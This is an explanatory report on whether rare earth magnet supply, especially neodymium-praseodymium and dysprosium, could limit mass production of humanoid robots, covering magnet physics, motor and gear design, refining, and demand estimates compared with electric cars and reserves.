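# Rare earth magnets and critical metals as limits on the mass production of robots

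## What are rare earth magnets, and why do robot joints use them?

Rare earth magnets are permanent magnets whose alloy contains rare earth elements, a family of seventeen chemically similar metals. The strongest kind on sale, neodymium-iron-boron (NdFeB), is used in the motors of nearly all current humanoid robots. In 2026 Emerson Alden, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compared forecasts of how many humanoids the world will build. The lowest was the bank Goldman Sachs's low case of 700,000 a year by 2035. The highest was Elon Musk's prediction of 10 billion humanoids by 2040, which would take almost a billion a year through the 2030s. China produced 91 percent of the world's refined magnet rare earths in 2024, according to *Rare Earth Elements* (2026), a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA). In April 2025 China put export controls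 on the scarcer ones. Whether mines, refineries and magnet factories could supply robots in such numbers, and keep up if robots began to build more robots, depends on how much of each metal a joint needs, which depends on what the metal does there.

### The metals in the magnet

Rare earths are the fifteen lanthanides plus scandium and yttrium. They are fairly plentiful in the Earth's crust, but they are called rare because they seldom occur in concentrations worth mining and because they are chemically similar and so hard to separate. They are grouped by atomic weight into light rare earths, which include lanthanum, cerium, praseodymium and neodymium, and heavy rare earths, which include terbium and dysprosium.

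Only four of the seventeen rare earths matter for NdFeB magnets. Neodymium and praseodymium serve nearly the same purpose and are usually sold together as NdPr. Manufacturers add small amounts of dysprosium and terbium, the two metals that "heavy rare earths" generally refers to in discussions of magnets. According to the IEA, magnets use about half of all rare earths by tonnage and 96 percent by value. S&P Global's *NdPr Market Report* (2026) estimates that robotics still made up only about 4 percent of NdPr demand in 2025, well behind small motors, electronics and electric cars.

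The magnetic part of the material is a crystal with the formula Nd₂Fe₁₄B, which is 72 percent iron, 27 percent neodymium and 1 percent boron by mass. Iron supplies most of the magnetism, but on its own it loses its magnetisation easily because nothing in the metal holds the magnetism to one direction. In the crystal, neodymium atoms tie the magnetism to a single axis, a property called magnetocrystalline anisotropy. Boron keeps the atoms in the arrangement that makes this possible. A finished magnet contains around 30 percent rare earth, somewhat more than the formula requires, because a neodymium-rich layer between the crystal grains helps to isolate them from one another.

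Replacing some of the neodymium with dysprosium or terbium helps the magnet keep its direction of magnetization, which matters most when the magnet is hot. It also makes the magnet weaker, because the magnetism of a dysprosium or terbium atom points against that of the iron around it. Alden estimates that it takes 2.5 kilograms of dysprosium to match the heat resistance of one kilogram of terbium, and therefore combines the two metals as "Dy-equivalent", meaning dysprosium plus 2.5 times terbium. Terbium costs more than four times as much per kilogram as dysprosium, so manufacturers keep it for motors that need both high torque and high heat resistance.

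### Strength, coercivity and heat

Two numbers describe a permanent magnet for an engineer's purposes. The energy product measures how much magnetic energy a given volume of magnet can maintain in the space around it, in kilojoules per cubic metre. A motor designer who has a higher energy product to work with can get the same field from a smaller and lighter magnet. Fischbacher, Kovacs and colleagues (2018), in *Micromagnetics of rare-earth efficient permanent magnets*, derive its upper limit:

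(BH)max = ¼ μ₀Ms²

Here Ms is the magnetisation of the material and μ₀ is the permeability of vacuum, a physical constant. Because the magnetisation is squared, a material with half the magnetisation has a quarter of the energy product. The value that Fischbacher and colleagues use for Nd₂Fe₁₄B, 1.61 tesla, gives an upper limit of about 516 kilojoules per cubic metre. S&P Global lists commercial NdFeB magnets at roughly 199 to 414 kilojoules per cubic metre, the highest range of any magnet type.

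Magnets are also rated by coercivity, the strength of the opposing field they can withstand before their magnetisation reverses. Every magnet in a motor faces opposing fields from its own poles and from the current in the windings. The Nd₂Fe₁₄B crystal could in theory resist 6.7 tesla, but S&P Global's range for commercial grades corresponds to only about 1.2 to 3.5 tesla.

Fischbacher and colleagues simulated a small magnet of 64 grains and added imperfections one at a time to find out where the rest goes. Slight misalignment of the grains lowered the limit from 6.7 to 4.8 tesla. Weakly magnetic material in the boundaries between grains took away another third. The grains' own opposing fields and random thermal fluctuations caused smaller losses. The boundary result suggests that a magnet maker can gain a good deal by treating only the surfaces of the grains. Grain-boundary diffusion does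 this by letting dysprosium or terbium seep in along the boundaries instead of mixing it through the whole alloy. Alden cites a 2022 US Department of Energy report's estimate that the technique often cuts the dysprosium needed by half or more.

Heat makes a neodymium magnet easier to demagnetize. Nd₂Fe₁₄B loses its magnetism at its Curie temperature of 285°C, but its coercivity falls substantially at much lower temperatures. A surge of current in a hot motor can then reverse some of the magnet's grains, even if the same surge would have had no lasting effect when the magnet was cold. The grains stay reversed after the motor cools, so the motor permanently loses part of its torque. Samarium-cobalt, the other commercial rare earth magnet, has a Curie temperature of more than 740°C and tolerates heat far better, but it costs more and has a lower energy product at temperatures up to about 180°C.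 Its buyers are mostly in aerospace and defence.

Manufacturers grade NdFeB magnets by how much heat they can withstand. From least to most heat-resistant, the grades are N, M, H, SH, UH, EH and AH. H-grade magnets work up to 120°C and SH up to 150°C, and the most resistant NdFeB magnets survive about 230°C. According to the Department of Energy, a kilogram of H-grade magnet without grain-boundary treatment contains 272 grams of NdPr and 28 grams of dysprosium, while a kilogram of SH contains 258 grams of NdPr and 42 grams of dysprosium, 50% more dysprosium than the H grade.

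Robot makers do not disclose which grades they buy. Alden assumes a mixture of H and SH because the copper windings in one manufacturer's joint motors may reach 155°C and the magnet runs cooler than the copper. This is a reasonable inference from one product line, and any estimate of a robot's dysprosium content depends heavily on the assumed grades.

### From magnet to torque

An electric motor makes torque in the narrow gap between its moving part, the rotor, and its stationary part, the stator. The magnets usually sit on the rotor and the copper windings in the stator. Field and current together drag the rotor's surface sideways, and the force per unit of surface is called the magnetic shear stress. Kirtley (2003), in *Class Notes 1*, of an MIT course on electric machines, gets from there to torque in three steps. A rotor of radius r and length ℓ has a curved surface of area 2πrℓ. Multiplying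 the area by the shear stress σ gives the total force. That force acts at a distance r from the axis, so the torque is

T = 2πr²ℓσ

and because the rotor's volume V is πr²ℓ, this is the same as T = 2Vσ. Torque is twice the rotor volume times the shear stress.

The shear stress is the product of the magnetic flux density in the gap (the strength of the field there) and the current per metre of the stator's surface. The flux density is limited because the iron that carries the field saturates. The current is limited because it heats the copper, and the insulation can only withstand a certain temperature. These limits keep the stress between a few kilopascals in small motors and about 100 kilopascals in very large, well-cooled ones.

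If weaker magnets reduce the field in the gap by 20 percent, the motor needs either 25 percent more rotor volume or 25 percent more current to produce the same torque. Heat in the copper rises with the square of the current, so 25 percent more current produces 56 percent more heat. The extra current also strengthens the field that opposes the magnets, and the extra heat makes any NdFeB magnet less resistant to demagnetization by that field. Neither option is attractive in a limb, where weight at the wrist loads the elbow and shoulder. Ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, may still be good enough for many larger joints.

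*Alternative Metrics to Select Motors for Quasi-Direct Drive Actuators* (2022) notes that heat often limits the torque a robot motor can sustain, as opposed to the torque it can deliver for a moment. One measure it discusses is a motor's torque divided by its mass and by the square root of its temperature rise. The measure uses the square root because torque rises in proportion to current while heating rises with the square of current, so doubling the torque quadruples the temperature rise.

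A robot holding a box at arm's length needs torque at zero speed. Mechanical power is torque times speed, so the joint's motor does no mechanical work, and all the electricity it draws turns into heat. A car's motor, by contrast, spends most of its working life turning and converts much of its electricity into motion. Current passes from winding to winding in a turning motor, but when the motor is still, one winding may have to carry its peak current for as long as the pose lasts. The heat must then escape through a closed limb, whereas a car usually has a liquid cooling circuit. Motors without permanent magnets would produce more heat when holding a pose, since they also need current to create their field.

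Electric cars use the more heat-resistant magnets, typically EH or AH by Alden's account, because carmakers let their compact, powerful motors run very hot. Fischbacher and colleagues give about 177°C for the magnets in a hybrid. If Alden's assumption about robot grades is right, a robot joint that cools poorly has to reduce its load before its magnets get anywhere near that temperature. Poor cooling therefore shortens the time the joint can work under load, but doesn't necessarily call for a higher grade of magnet.

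### Gears, screws and the number of motors

Most robot joints have gears between the motor and the limb, which trade speed for torque. Engineers call the complete unit of motor, gears, sensors and electronics an actuator. The gearing determines how large the motor has to be, which affects how much magnet material the robot contains.

Humanoids have used electric motors with high-ratio gears by default since the mid-1980s, according to *Bipedal Humanoid Hardware Design* (Ficht and Behnke, 2021). The usual choice is strain-wave gearing, often called by the trade name Harmonic Drive. An oval plug on the motor shaft flexes a thin toothed cup inside a rigid ring that has two more teeth than the cup. Each turn of the plug shifts the cup by two teeth, so a cup with 200 teeth gives a ratio of 100 to 1. The gear is also flat and very precise. But such a high ratio transmits shocks badly when the robot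 hits something, and it makes motor current a less reliable measure of joint torque, which a robot could otherwise use to sense what it touches. It also multiplies the rotor's apparent inertia by the square of the ratio, a factor of 10,000 at 100 to 1.

The quasi-direct drive avoids much of this by pairing a large, flat, high-torque motor with a gear ratio between about 6 to 1 and 10 to 1. At 10 to 1 the inertia factor is only 100, and the joint yields when pushed. Ficht and Behnke trace the design to an actuator for MIT's four-legged Mini Cheetah robot. The actuator's 6 to 1 gear fits inside the motor. Widening a motor is a more efficient way to raise its torque than lengthening it, since torque grows with the square of the radius but only in proportion to the length.

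A higher gear ratio allows a smaller motor. *The NING Humanoid* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a 20-kilogram robot whose knee actuator delivers up to 150 newton-metres through a 10 to 1 gear. Leaving friction aside, the motor must produce 15 newton-metres. At a shear stress of 20 kilopascals, a plausible value for a small machine, Kirtley's relation gives a rotor volume of 375 cubic centimetres, a little more than a drinks can. With a 100 to 1 gear, the motor would need a tenth of the torque and a rotor of less than 40 cubic centimetres, but the joint would turn a tenth as fast at the same motor speed. If the motor were kept the same size instead, the higher gearing would let it hold a pose with a tenth of the current and a hundredth of the heat.

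A geared actuator is not necessarily much lighter as a whole. Nguyen, Coelho and Kim (2026), in *Draft*, surveyed 114 actuators, nearly all from commercial catalogues: 33 quasi-direct drives, 33 with planetary gears at ratios from 7 to 64, and 48 with high ratios of 50 to 161, mostly strain-wave. They found that, for a given output torque, the gear ratio made hardly any difference to the weight, though ten times the gearing went with about a third less volume. At higher ratios, steel gears seem to take the place of magnets, copper and iron in the actuator's weight. Alden accordingly links the lower published estimates of magnet mass per robot to high gear ratios and the higher ones to quasi-direct drives. Western companies tend to use high gear ratios, while Chinese companies, which can buy magnets cheaply, tend to use quasi-direct drives.

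Some joints use a linear actuator, in which the motor spins a screw and a nut travels along it, pushing or pulling the limb. Ball screws have steel balls between the screw and the nut. Roller screws use threaded rollers instead, which spread the load over a larger contact area and so bear heavier forces in the same space. The screw also acts as a high-ratio gear. If each turn advances the nut by 5 millimetres and the nut pulls on a lever 5 centimetres long, the screw and lever together act like a gear of about 63 to 1, so the motor can be correspondingly small.

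The number of motors in a humanoid depends on what its designer wants it to do, especially with its hands. A leg that moves roughly like a human's needs six: three at the hip, one at the knee and two at the ankle. Ficht and Behnke list twelve humanoids built up to 2019. Eleven have between 16 actuators (Digit, from Agility Robotics) and 57 (Honda's Asimo), while the twelfth, a Japanese research robot called Kengoro, has 106, which imitate human muscles. Three of the twelve were hydraulic, including two versions of Boston Dynamics' Atlas, but Boston Dynamics switched to an electric Atlas in 2024. The NING robot has 18 joints, and the model humanoid that Nguyen and colleagues use as an example has 29. In the humanoids Nguyen and colleagues examined, actuators made up a median 54 percent of the body's mass.

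### From ore to magnet

Rare earths pass through several industries between the deposit and the motor, and a shortage can arise in any of them. Hard-rock mine operators crush and mill the ore, then use flotation, gravity and magnetic sorting to concentrate the rare earth minerals. Clay deposits, which are richer in dysprosium and terbium, need no crushing because the metals cling loosely to the clay and a leaching solution can wash them out. In both cases, a chemical plant then purifies the result into a compound that still contains all the rare earths mixed together.

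Refiners next separate the mixture into individual oxides by passing it through long chains of solvent baths that gradually sort it. The IEA calls this the technical core of the business. Other plants turn the oxides into metal, commonly by running an electric current through molten salt, and melt the metal with iron and boron to make an alloy. Magnet makers grind the alloy to powder and press it in a magnetic field so that the grains point the same way. They then sinter the powder, heating it until the particles fuse without fully melting. Finally, they cut, coat and magnetise the blocks. A cheaper method binds the powder with plastic, but these bonded magnets are weaker, so motors that need high torque use the sintered kind.

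Statistics for the early steps of production give the weight of rare earth oxide (REO) rather than of the metal that goes into magnets. Oxygen makes up about 14 percent of the oxide's weight. S&P Global estimates that the world consumed 108,000 tonnes of NdPr oxide in 2025, which contained about 93,000 tonnes of metal. Making a kilogram of magnet that contains 300 grams of rare earth metal takes about 350 grams of oxide, not counting losses in cutting.

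Reserves are the part of known deposits that companies could mine at a profit today, so the figure changes with prices, technology and exploration. The Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains* puts China's reserves at 44 million tonnes of oxide and its 2025 mine production at 270,000 tonnes. At that rate, the reserves would last about 160 years. Both figures cover all the rare earths, including cerium and lanthanum, which are of little use in these magnets but make up almost half of the tonnage on the market. Large reserves do not guarantee large output. Brazil has the second-largest reserves in the world, at 21 million tonnes, but is not among the four biggest producers. Myanmar is among the four, and much of the 22,000 tonnes it produced in 2025 was rich in the heavy elements, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much it has left.

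## How much neodymium and dysprosium would one robot need, and how much would a billion?

Alden estimates that a humanoid robot contains 0.57 to 1.3 kilograms of NdPr and 35 to 79 grams of dysprosium. At the middle of those ranges, a billion humanoids would contain about ten times the NdPr that the world used in 2025 and twelve times the heavy rare earths sold in 2024. These figures depend on the mass of magnet in each robot, which is hard to check.

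### One humanoid

Alden starts from published estimates of 2 to 4.5 kilograms of NdFeB magnet per humanoid. To allow for grain-boundary diffusion, Alden halves the Department of Energy's figures of 28 and 42 grams of dysprosium per kilogram for H and SH magnets, and assumes that a robot uses equal amounts of the two grades. A kilogram of robot magnet then contains 17.5 grams of dysprosium on average. NdPr takes the place of the dysprosium saved, so its average content rises from 265 to 282.5 grams. For the whole robot this gives:

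- Dysprosium: from 2 × 17.5 = 35 grams to 4.5 × 17.5 = 79 grams
- NdPr: from 2 × 282.5 = 565 grams to 4.5 × 282.5 = 1,271 grams

A robot in the middle of the range, with 3.25 kilograms of magnet, contains 0.92 kilograms of NdPr and 57 grams of dysprosium. About 23 grams of terbium would have the same effect as the dysprosium.

The NdPr figure barely depends on the grade, because every composition in the calculation contains 258 to 286 grams per kilogram. The dysprosium figure is much less certain. Alden notes that raising or lowering the average grade by one step would change a robot's heavy rare earths by up to 50 percent. Without grain-boundary diffusion treatment, the dysprosium figure would double. A robot with 2 kilograms of treated H-grade magnet would contain 28 grams of dysprosium, while one with 4.5 kilograms of untreated SH would contain 189 grams, nearly seven times as much. If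 robots needed the grades that carmakers use, which contain 4.25 to 5.5 percent heavy rare earths even after treatment, 3.25 kilograms of magnet would contain 138 to 179 grams of heavy rare earths.

The NdPr costs little compared with the rest of the robot. Making 0.92 kilograms of the metal takes about 1.07 kilograms of oxide, which costs $128 at S&P Global's reported mid-2026 price of $120 per kilogram. Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026) estimates that the parts of a Chinese-built humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025 and will cost less than $17,000 by 2030. Even a tenfold rise in the NdPr price would add only about $1,150 to the cheaper robot, or 7 percent. In a shortage, robot makers could probably outbid many other magnet buyers, provided that suppliers were willing and allowed to sell to them.

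### How good are the estimates of magnet mass?

Other published figures fall within Alden's range, but they come mostly from banks and market researchers who do not show how they calculated them. Capolingua's *Rise of the machines* reports that Morgan Stanley put a humanoid's NdPr at 0.9 kilograms in 2025, which corresponds to 3.2 kilograms of magnet at Alden's composition. The same year, the market research firm Adamas Intelligence forecast in *Tesla could capture half the US humanoid robot market by 2027* that 36,700 American humanoids would need 100 to 150 tonnes of magnets, or 2.7 to 4.1 kilograms each. By spring 2026 the firm expected about 4 kilograms of magnets in each advanced robot, according to its *Humanoid robotics sector accelerates on multiple commercialization fronts in March*.

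*March Pr-Nd Drop Likely Due to Weak Demand Outlook* (2026), from the Chinese price-reporting firm Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), gives a lower figure, an average of 2.55 kilograms per robot, for "humanoid and high-end robots". SMM's totals imply that China will build roughly 220,000 such robots in 2026, several times the number of humanoids on the market, so the average is a poor guide to humanoids in particular.

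These estimates differ too much to be copies of a single original, but they may still share sources. index.vn's *NdFeB magnets could become a bottleneck in mass production of humanoid robots*, a news report on a Morgan Stanley note, gives 3.5 to 4 kilograms for Tesla's Optimus Gen 2, so more than one of the estimates may come from Morgan Stanley. Alden's midpoint is close to Morgan Stanley's 0.9 kilograms, but this is weak confirmation because the two may share a source. The obvious check would be to weigh the magnets from a dismantled robot, which neither Adamas nor SMM describes doing. The motor specifications that Alden cites from the manufacturer Kollmorgen concern winding temperature, which helps determine the magnets' grade but not their mass.

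A rough calculation from motor physics suggests that the range is at least reasonable. By Kirtley's torque relation, the area that the magnets have to cover is

A = T / (rσ)

The knee motor of the NING humanoid has to produce 15 newton-metres of torque before its 10 to 1 gear. At a shear stress of 20 kilopascals, a rotor 12 centimetres across would need 125 square centimetres of magnet. If the magnets are 3 millimetres thick, they weigh about 285 grams. Eight motors of that size would contain 2.3 kilograms of magnet, not counting those in the arms and hands.

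With a 100 to 1 gear and a rotor 6 centimetres across, the same knee would need only about 57 grams of magnet. If every joint were built this way, the robot could contain less than 2 kilograms of magnet, the bottom of Alden's range. The rotor sizes and magnet thickness are assumptions. Real magnets may be lighter, because a motor can exceed 20 kilopascals in short bursts. The calculation supports "a few kilograms" for robots with large, lightly geared leg motors, and gives some reason to think that other designs need less.

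### Factory robots

Most robots at work today are industrial arms. Factories worldwide installed more than 600,000 of them in 2025 and had 5 million in use, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026). SMM assumes an average of 20 kilograms of magnets per industrial robot and estimates that these robots used 16,783 tonnes of magnets in 2025. That would be enough for about 5 million humanoids.

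SMM's count of robots is hard to reconcile with the federation's. SMM expects Chinese factories to make 868,200 industrial robots in 2026, 15 percent more than the year before, which implies about 755,000 in 2025. The federation counted fewer installations than that worldwide. China installed 295,000 in 2024, or 54 percent of the global total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). Exports cannot explain the difference, because the global total would include exported robots. SMM uses the definition from China's National Bureau of Statistics, which probably counts simpler machines that the federation leaves out. SMM's totals also imply about 22 kilograms per robot in 2025 and 21 in 2026, slightly more than its stated average.

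Another check is S&P Global's estimate that robotics accounts for about 4 percent of NdPr demand. Four percent of 108,000 tonnes of oxide is 4,300 tonnes, which contains 3,700 tonnes of metal, enough for about 13,000 tonnes of magnets at Alden's composition. For China alone, SMM's figures for industrial and service robots total 18,500 tonnes, around 40 percent more. At 20 kilograms each, the federation's 600,000 robots would need 12,000 tonnes. Adding SMM's 1,700 tonnes for service robots gives 13,700 tonnes, close to the figure derived from S&P Global's estimate.

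Despite this match, 20 kilograms seems too high for an average that includes many small arms. An industrial arm typically has six joints, so each motor would contain more than 3 kilograms of magnet, compared with Alden's figure of 1.8 kilograms for the drive motor of a battery-electric car. S&P Global describes its robotics category as "high-efficiency motors and actuators", which may include a good deal of other automation. Factory robots probably use less than 17,000 tonnes of magnets, but these sources do not support a more precise estimate.

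Makers of robot arms are also economising on magnets. SMM expects their use of them to rise by 9 percent in 2026 while output rises by 15 percent, and attributes the difference to redesigned motors, alternative materials and pressure on costs.

### How many humanoids?

Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). It counted 16,000 installations in all of 2025, according to OODA Loop's *China dominates global humanoid robot market with over 80% of installations*.

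Other counts differ, partly because there is no standard definition of a humanoid or a shipment. For the first half of 2026, Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 and Counterpoint more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, as 凤凰网's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026) reports. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) puts China's share of the IDC total at more than 19,000.

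The disagreement hardly matters yet for metal demand. At 3.25 kilograms of magnet each, 38,000 humanoids contain about 124 tonnes, including 35 tonnes of NdPr and 2 tonnes of dysprosium. The 35 tonnes of NdPr is about 0.04 percent of what the world uses in a year. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the newer models are small robots for education and companionship.

Forecasts of humanoid robot shipments in 2030 differ by a factor of nearly five. Goldman Sachs' *The global market for humanoid robots could reach $38 billion by 2035* (February 2024) forecast more than 250,000. In March 2026, Bank of America's analysts forecast 1.2 million. IDC raised its forecast by about half in September 2026, to more than 750,000. Morgan Stanley forecasts 446,000 for China alone, counting only sales to outside customers, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026).

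Recent revisions to shipment forecasts have mostly been upward. Liao (2026), in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, reports that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China's 2026 shipments from 28,000 to 50,000. Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 sales worldwide this year, however, looks too optimistic. By Counterpoint's count, reaching it would take about 52,000 sales in the fourth quarter, three times as many as in the third.

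Goldman Sachs's central forecast from 2024 is 1.4 million robots a year in 2035, and Bank of America's is 10 million. In *Rare earths*, Adamas Intelligence expects annual production to be in the tens of millions by 2040 and thinks robots will be the largest users of NdFeB magnets by then.

Beyond that date, forecasters usually give the number of robots in use instead of the number built each year. Bank of America expects 300 million in use by 2040 and 3 billion by 2060. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) gives more than 1 billion by 2050, a figure the bank still used in May 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). At an investment conference in 2024, Musk predicted at least 10 billion.

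Working out yearly production from a total stock of robots requires an assumption about timing. Bank of America's yearly figures add up to about 29 million humanoids by the end of 2035. Reaching 300 million by the end of 2040 would require making an average of 54 million a year, even if no robots were scrapped.

### From a million to a billion a year

The table applies Alden's midpoint of 3.25 kilograms of magnet per robot to different levels of annual production. It compares the NdPr needed with 2025 consumption of 93,000 tonnes of metal, not oxide, and the dysprosium needed with the 2024 supply of heavy rare earths. For that supply, Alden uses IEA figures of 2,700 tonnes of dysprosium and 800 tonnes of terbium, together equivalent to 4,700 tonnes of dysprosium.

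| Humanoids a year | Magnets (tonnes) | NdPr metal (tonnes) | Compared with 2025 use | Dysprosium (tonnes) | Compared with 2024 heavy supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3,250 | 920 | 1% | 57 | 1.2% |
| 10 million | 32,500 | 9,200 | 10% | 570 | 12% |
| 100 million | 325,000 | 92,000 | 99% | 5,700 | 121% |
| 1 billion | 3.25 million | 920,000 | 9.9 times | 57,000 | 12 times |

These figures use the middle of Alden's magnet range. Using the low or high end would lower or raise them all by 38 percent. A billion robots a year would then need 6 to 14 times the NdPr of 2025 and 7 to 17 times the heavy rare earths of 2024. Using different magnet grades would widen the heavy rare earth range further.

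Alden also gives a 2024 figure of 87,000 tonnes for NdPr, apparently measured as metal rather than oxide. S&P Global expects growth of about 6 percent a year, and at that rate, 93,000 tonnes of metal in 2025 implies 88,000 in 2024. If Alden's figure were for oxide, there would be an unexplained 24 percent jump from 2024 to 2025.

The demand in the table would add to what cars, wind turbines and other products already use. At 100 million humanoids a year, the world would need roughly twice its present supply of both groups of metals. At 1 million a year, a target Musk has set for Tesla alone, the extra demand would be hard to notice in global statistics, but it could still matter a lot to a company that cannot buy from China.

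S&P Global expects robotics demand for NdPr to double between 2025 and 2030, an increase of about 4,300 tonnes of oxide. If all of that went into humanoids, it would be enough for around 4 million a year, more than three times Bank of America's 2030 forecast.

The table counts only metal that ends up in the robot. Magnet makers cut away part of each block as scrap, and S&P Global estimates that recycling, much of it from this scrap, provides 34 percent of the world's NdPr supply. If a third of the material becomes scrap, factories have to process about 1.5 times as much metal as the finished magnets contain. Most of the scrap is recycled into new magnets, so it increases the need for processing capacity and metal in circulation more than the need for mining.

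Humanoids would strain the supply of heavy rare earths slightly more than the supply of light ones. Alden's average robot needs 6.2 kilograms of Dy-equivalent per 100 kilograms of NdPr, while the heavy metals sold in 2024 amounted to 5.4 kilograms per 100. If robot makers chose only H-grade magnets, the robot's figure would fall to about 4.9, and the light supply would be strained more. Alden argues that a humanoid boom would shift demand from heavy towards light rare earths, which is true relative to electric cars, because they use more heat-resistant magnets, but not relative to the market as a whole.

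### The comparison with electric cars

People bought 21 million electric cars and plug-in hybrids in 2025. Alden calculates that these cars contained 19.4 million motors with NdFeB magnets, and assumes 1.8 kilograms of magnet per motor in battery-electric cars and 1.1 kilograms in plug-in hybrids. That gives a total of 30,100 tonnes, or an average of 1.4 kilograms across all the cars sold, including those without NdFeB magnets.

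A humanoid contains more than twice as much magnet as the average electric car, but the car's magnets contain 2.8 times as much heavy rare earth per kilogram. The car therefore has about 70 grams of Dy-equivalent and the robot 57. Electric cars used 1,470 tonnes in total, or 31 percent of the world's supply. At 57 grams per robot, the same amount would be enough for about 26 million humanoids a year, which is Alden's figure.

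The comparison shows that an industry grew to that level of heavy rare earth use within the existing market, but it is subject to the same uncertainty about robot magnets. At 3.25 kilograms of magnet per robot, 32 million humanoids would use as much heavy rare earth as the cars if all the robots' magnets were H grade, and 21 million would if all were SH grade. With the equal mix of grades and no saving from grain-boundary diffusion, the number would be 13 million.

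Alden concludes that 10 million humanoids would use more NdPr than a year's production of electric cars. This holds only if the count for cars is limited to the motors that drive the wheels, whose magnets contain about 7,600 tonnes of NdPr, compared with 9,200 tonnes for the robots. S&P Global attributes 25 percent of NdPr consumption to hybrid and electric vehicles, which is 27,000 tonnes of oxide or 23,000 tonnes of metal. That figure includes ordinary hybrids, as well as loudspeakers, air conditioning and other parts. By this wider count, about 25 million humanoids would use as much NdPr as the vehicles.

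Electric two-wheelers use magnets on a similar scale. SMM puts China's 2025 production at 54.1 million, with about 450 grams of magnet in each. Together they would have needed about 24,000 tonnes of magnets, enough for 7.5 million humanoids.

### Where "186 times" comes from

Adamas Intelligence's *The mountains of metals needed for 10 billion humanoid robots* calculated what it would take to fulfill Musk's prediction of 10 billion humanoids by 2040. Building them would consume 186 times the world's current annual production of NdFeB magnets and require a 93-fold increase in production capacity.

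The larger number, 186, compares the magnets in all 10 billion robots with the magnet output of a single year. The robots would take many years to build, so no one year would require 186 times as many magnets. The smaller number, 93, is for the peak year and depends on an assumption about growth. Adamas assumes the world will make 5 million humanoids in 2030 and then increase production by 99 percent a year. At that pace, nearly half of the 10 billion robots would be built in 2040, so the multiple for that year is about half of 186.

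Building the same 10 billion robots at an even pace over fifteen years would require about 12 times current magnet production each year, instead of 93 times in the final year. An even pace is no more realistic, since it would have to start at 670 million robots a year, but it shows that most of the 93-fold peak comes from the chosen growth path. That path would also leave the world with enormous magnet factories and far fewer orders once the target was reached.

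Adamas does not state the magnet mass behind its calculation. If it assumed the 4 kilograms per robot that it gives elsewhere, 10 billion robots would need 40 million tonnes of magnets, and dividing by 186 implies world production of 215,000 tonnes a year. By S&P Global's figures, about 97 percent of NdPr goes into NdFeB magnets, and the amount used in 2025 would make up to 320,000 tonnes of magnets at Alden's composition. If a third of that became factory scrap, about 210,000 tonnes of finished magnets would remain, close to the implied figure. It is therefore plausible that Adamas assumed 4 kilograms, though other combinations of magnet mass and world production would give the same ratio.

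Ryan Castilloux, the managing director of Adamas, gave S&P Global (2026) a softer figure in February, saying that Musk's target would take "more than 100 times" current production. The two statements are compatible, since Alden's range of magnet masses and annual production of 210,000 to 320,000 tonnes give a range of about 60 to 210 times.

The calculation also assumes that every robot uses rare earth magnets, that no magnets are recycled and that no worn-out robots are replaced. It keeps the amount of magnet per robot constant, although Adamas expects the average number of motors per robot to rise from about 36 towards 78, roughly the number of joints it counts in a human body. Many of the additional motors would be small ones in the hands, so magnet mass need not double with the motor count.

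In the article, Adamas calls the scenario of 10 billion humanoids by 2040 unrealistic. The firm's own forecast at the time was less than 1 percent of that production.

### Ten billion robots and the world's reserves

At Alden's midpoint, 10 billion humanoids would contain 9.2 million tonnes of NdPr metal, which takes 10.7 million tonnes of oxide to make. Capolingua, citing the US Geological Survey, puts world rare earth reserves at about 90 million tonnes of oxide, counting all seventeen elements. NdPr makes up roughly a fifth of the rare earths in a typical large deposit. If that share held across all reserves, they would contain about 18 million tonnes of NdPr oxide.

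One billion robots would need about 6 percent of present reserves. Ten billion would need around 60 percent, or between 37 and 82 percent across Alden's range of magnet masses. These figures leave out the metal that miners and refiners fail to recover from the ore. The first 10 billion robots would therefore probably fit within present reserves, but without much to spare for other uses.

Heavy rare earths are harder to assess because published reserve totals do not list them separately. Ten billion robots would contain 570,000 tonnes of dysprosium, equal to 121 years of heavy rare earth supply at the 2024 rate. To provide that much, or about 660,000 tonnes as oxide, dysprosium would have to make up at least 0.7 percent of all rare earth reserves, with terbium counted at its Dy-equivalent value. Alden points out that deposits dominated by light rare earths hold only traces of the heavy ones.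 Some clay deposits are far richer, but the missing figure for Myanmar leaves a large gap in any total. If the magnets need as much dysprosium as Alden assumes, the heavy metals look more likely than NdPr to be limited by known reserves.

Neither comparison shows a fixed physical limit, because reserves can grow. Companies have had little reason to explore for more metal than they could sell in the next few decades, and the NdPr in today's reserves alone would last well over a century at present demand.

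Robots also wear out, and replacing them becomes the main source of demand once their number stops growing. If N robots are in use and each lasts L years, factories have to build N/L a year to keep the number constant. Ten billion robots that each last ten years would need a billion replacements a year, as shown in the bottom row of the table. A five-year life would double that. Morgan Stanley's billion robots would need 100 million replacements a year at a ten-year life, and building them would take about as much NdPr as the world uses now.

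Morgan Stanley's projections, as reported by Capolingua, give the same order of magnitude. The bank expects humanoids to add 40 percent to NdPr demand by 2040 and 167 percent by 2050. Measured against the 87,000 tonnes of 2024, the 2050 increase is about 145,000 tonnes, enough for some 160 million robots a year at the bank's 0.9 kilograms each. That is more robots than would be needed to replace those wearing out after ten years, as expected while the stock is still growing.

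Without recycling, keeping 10 billion robots in service would soon exhaust today's reserves. Building the first generation would leave about 7 million tonnes of NdPr oxide, and replacing a billion robots a year would use that up in seven years. If recyclers recovered 90 percent of the metal from worn-out robots, mines would have to supply only enough new NdPr for 100 million robots a year. That is still about as much as today's entire supply, and far more than recyclers now recover from discarded products, since most recycled NdPr comes from factory scrap.

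## Could cobalt, copper, lithium or another metal run short first?

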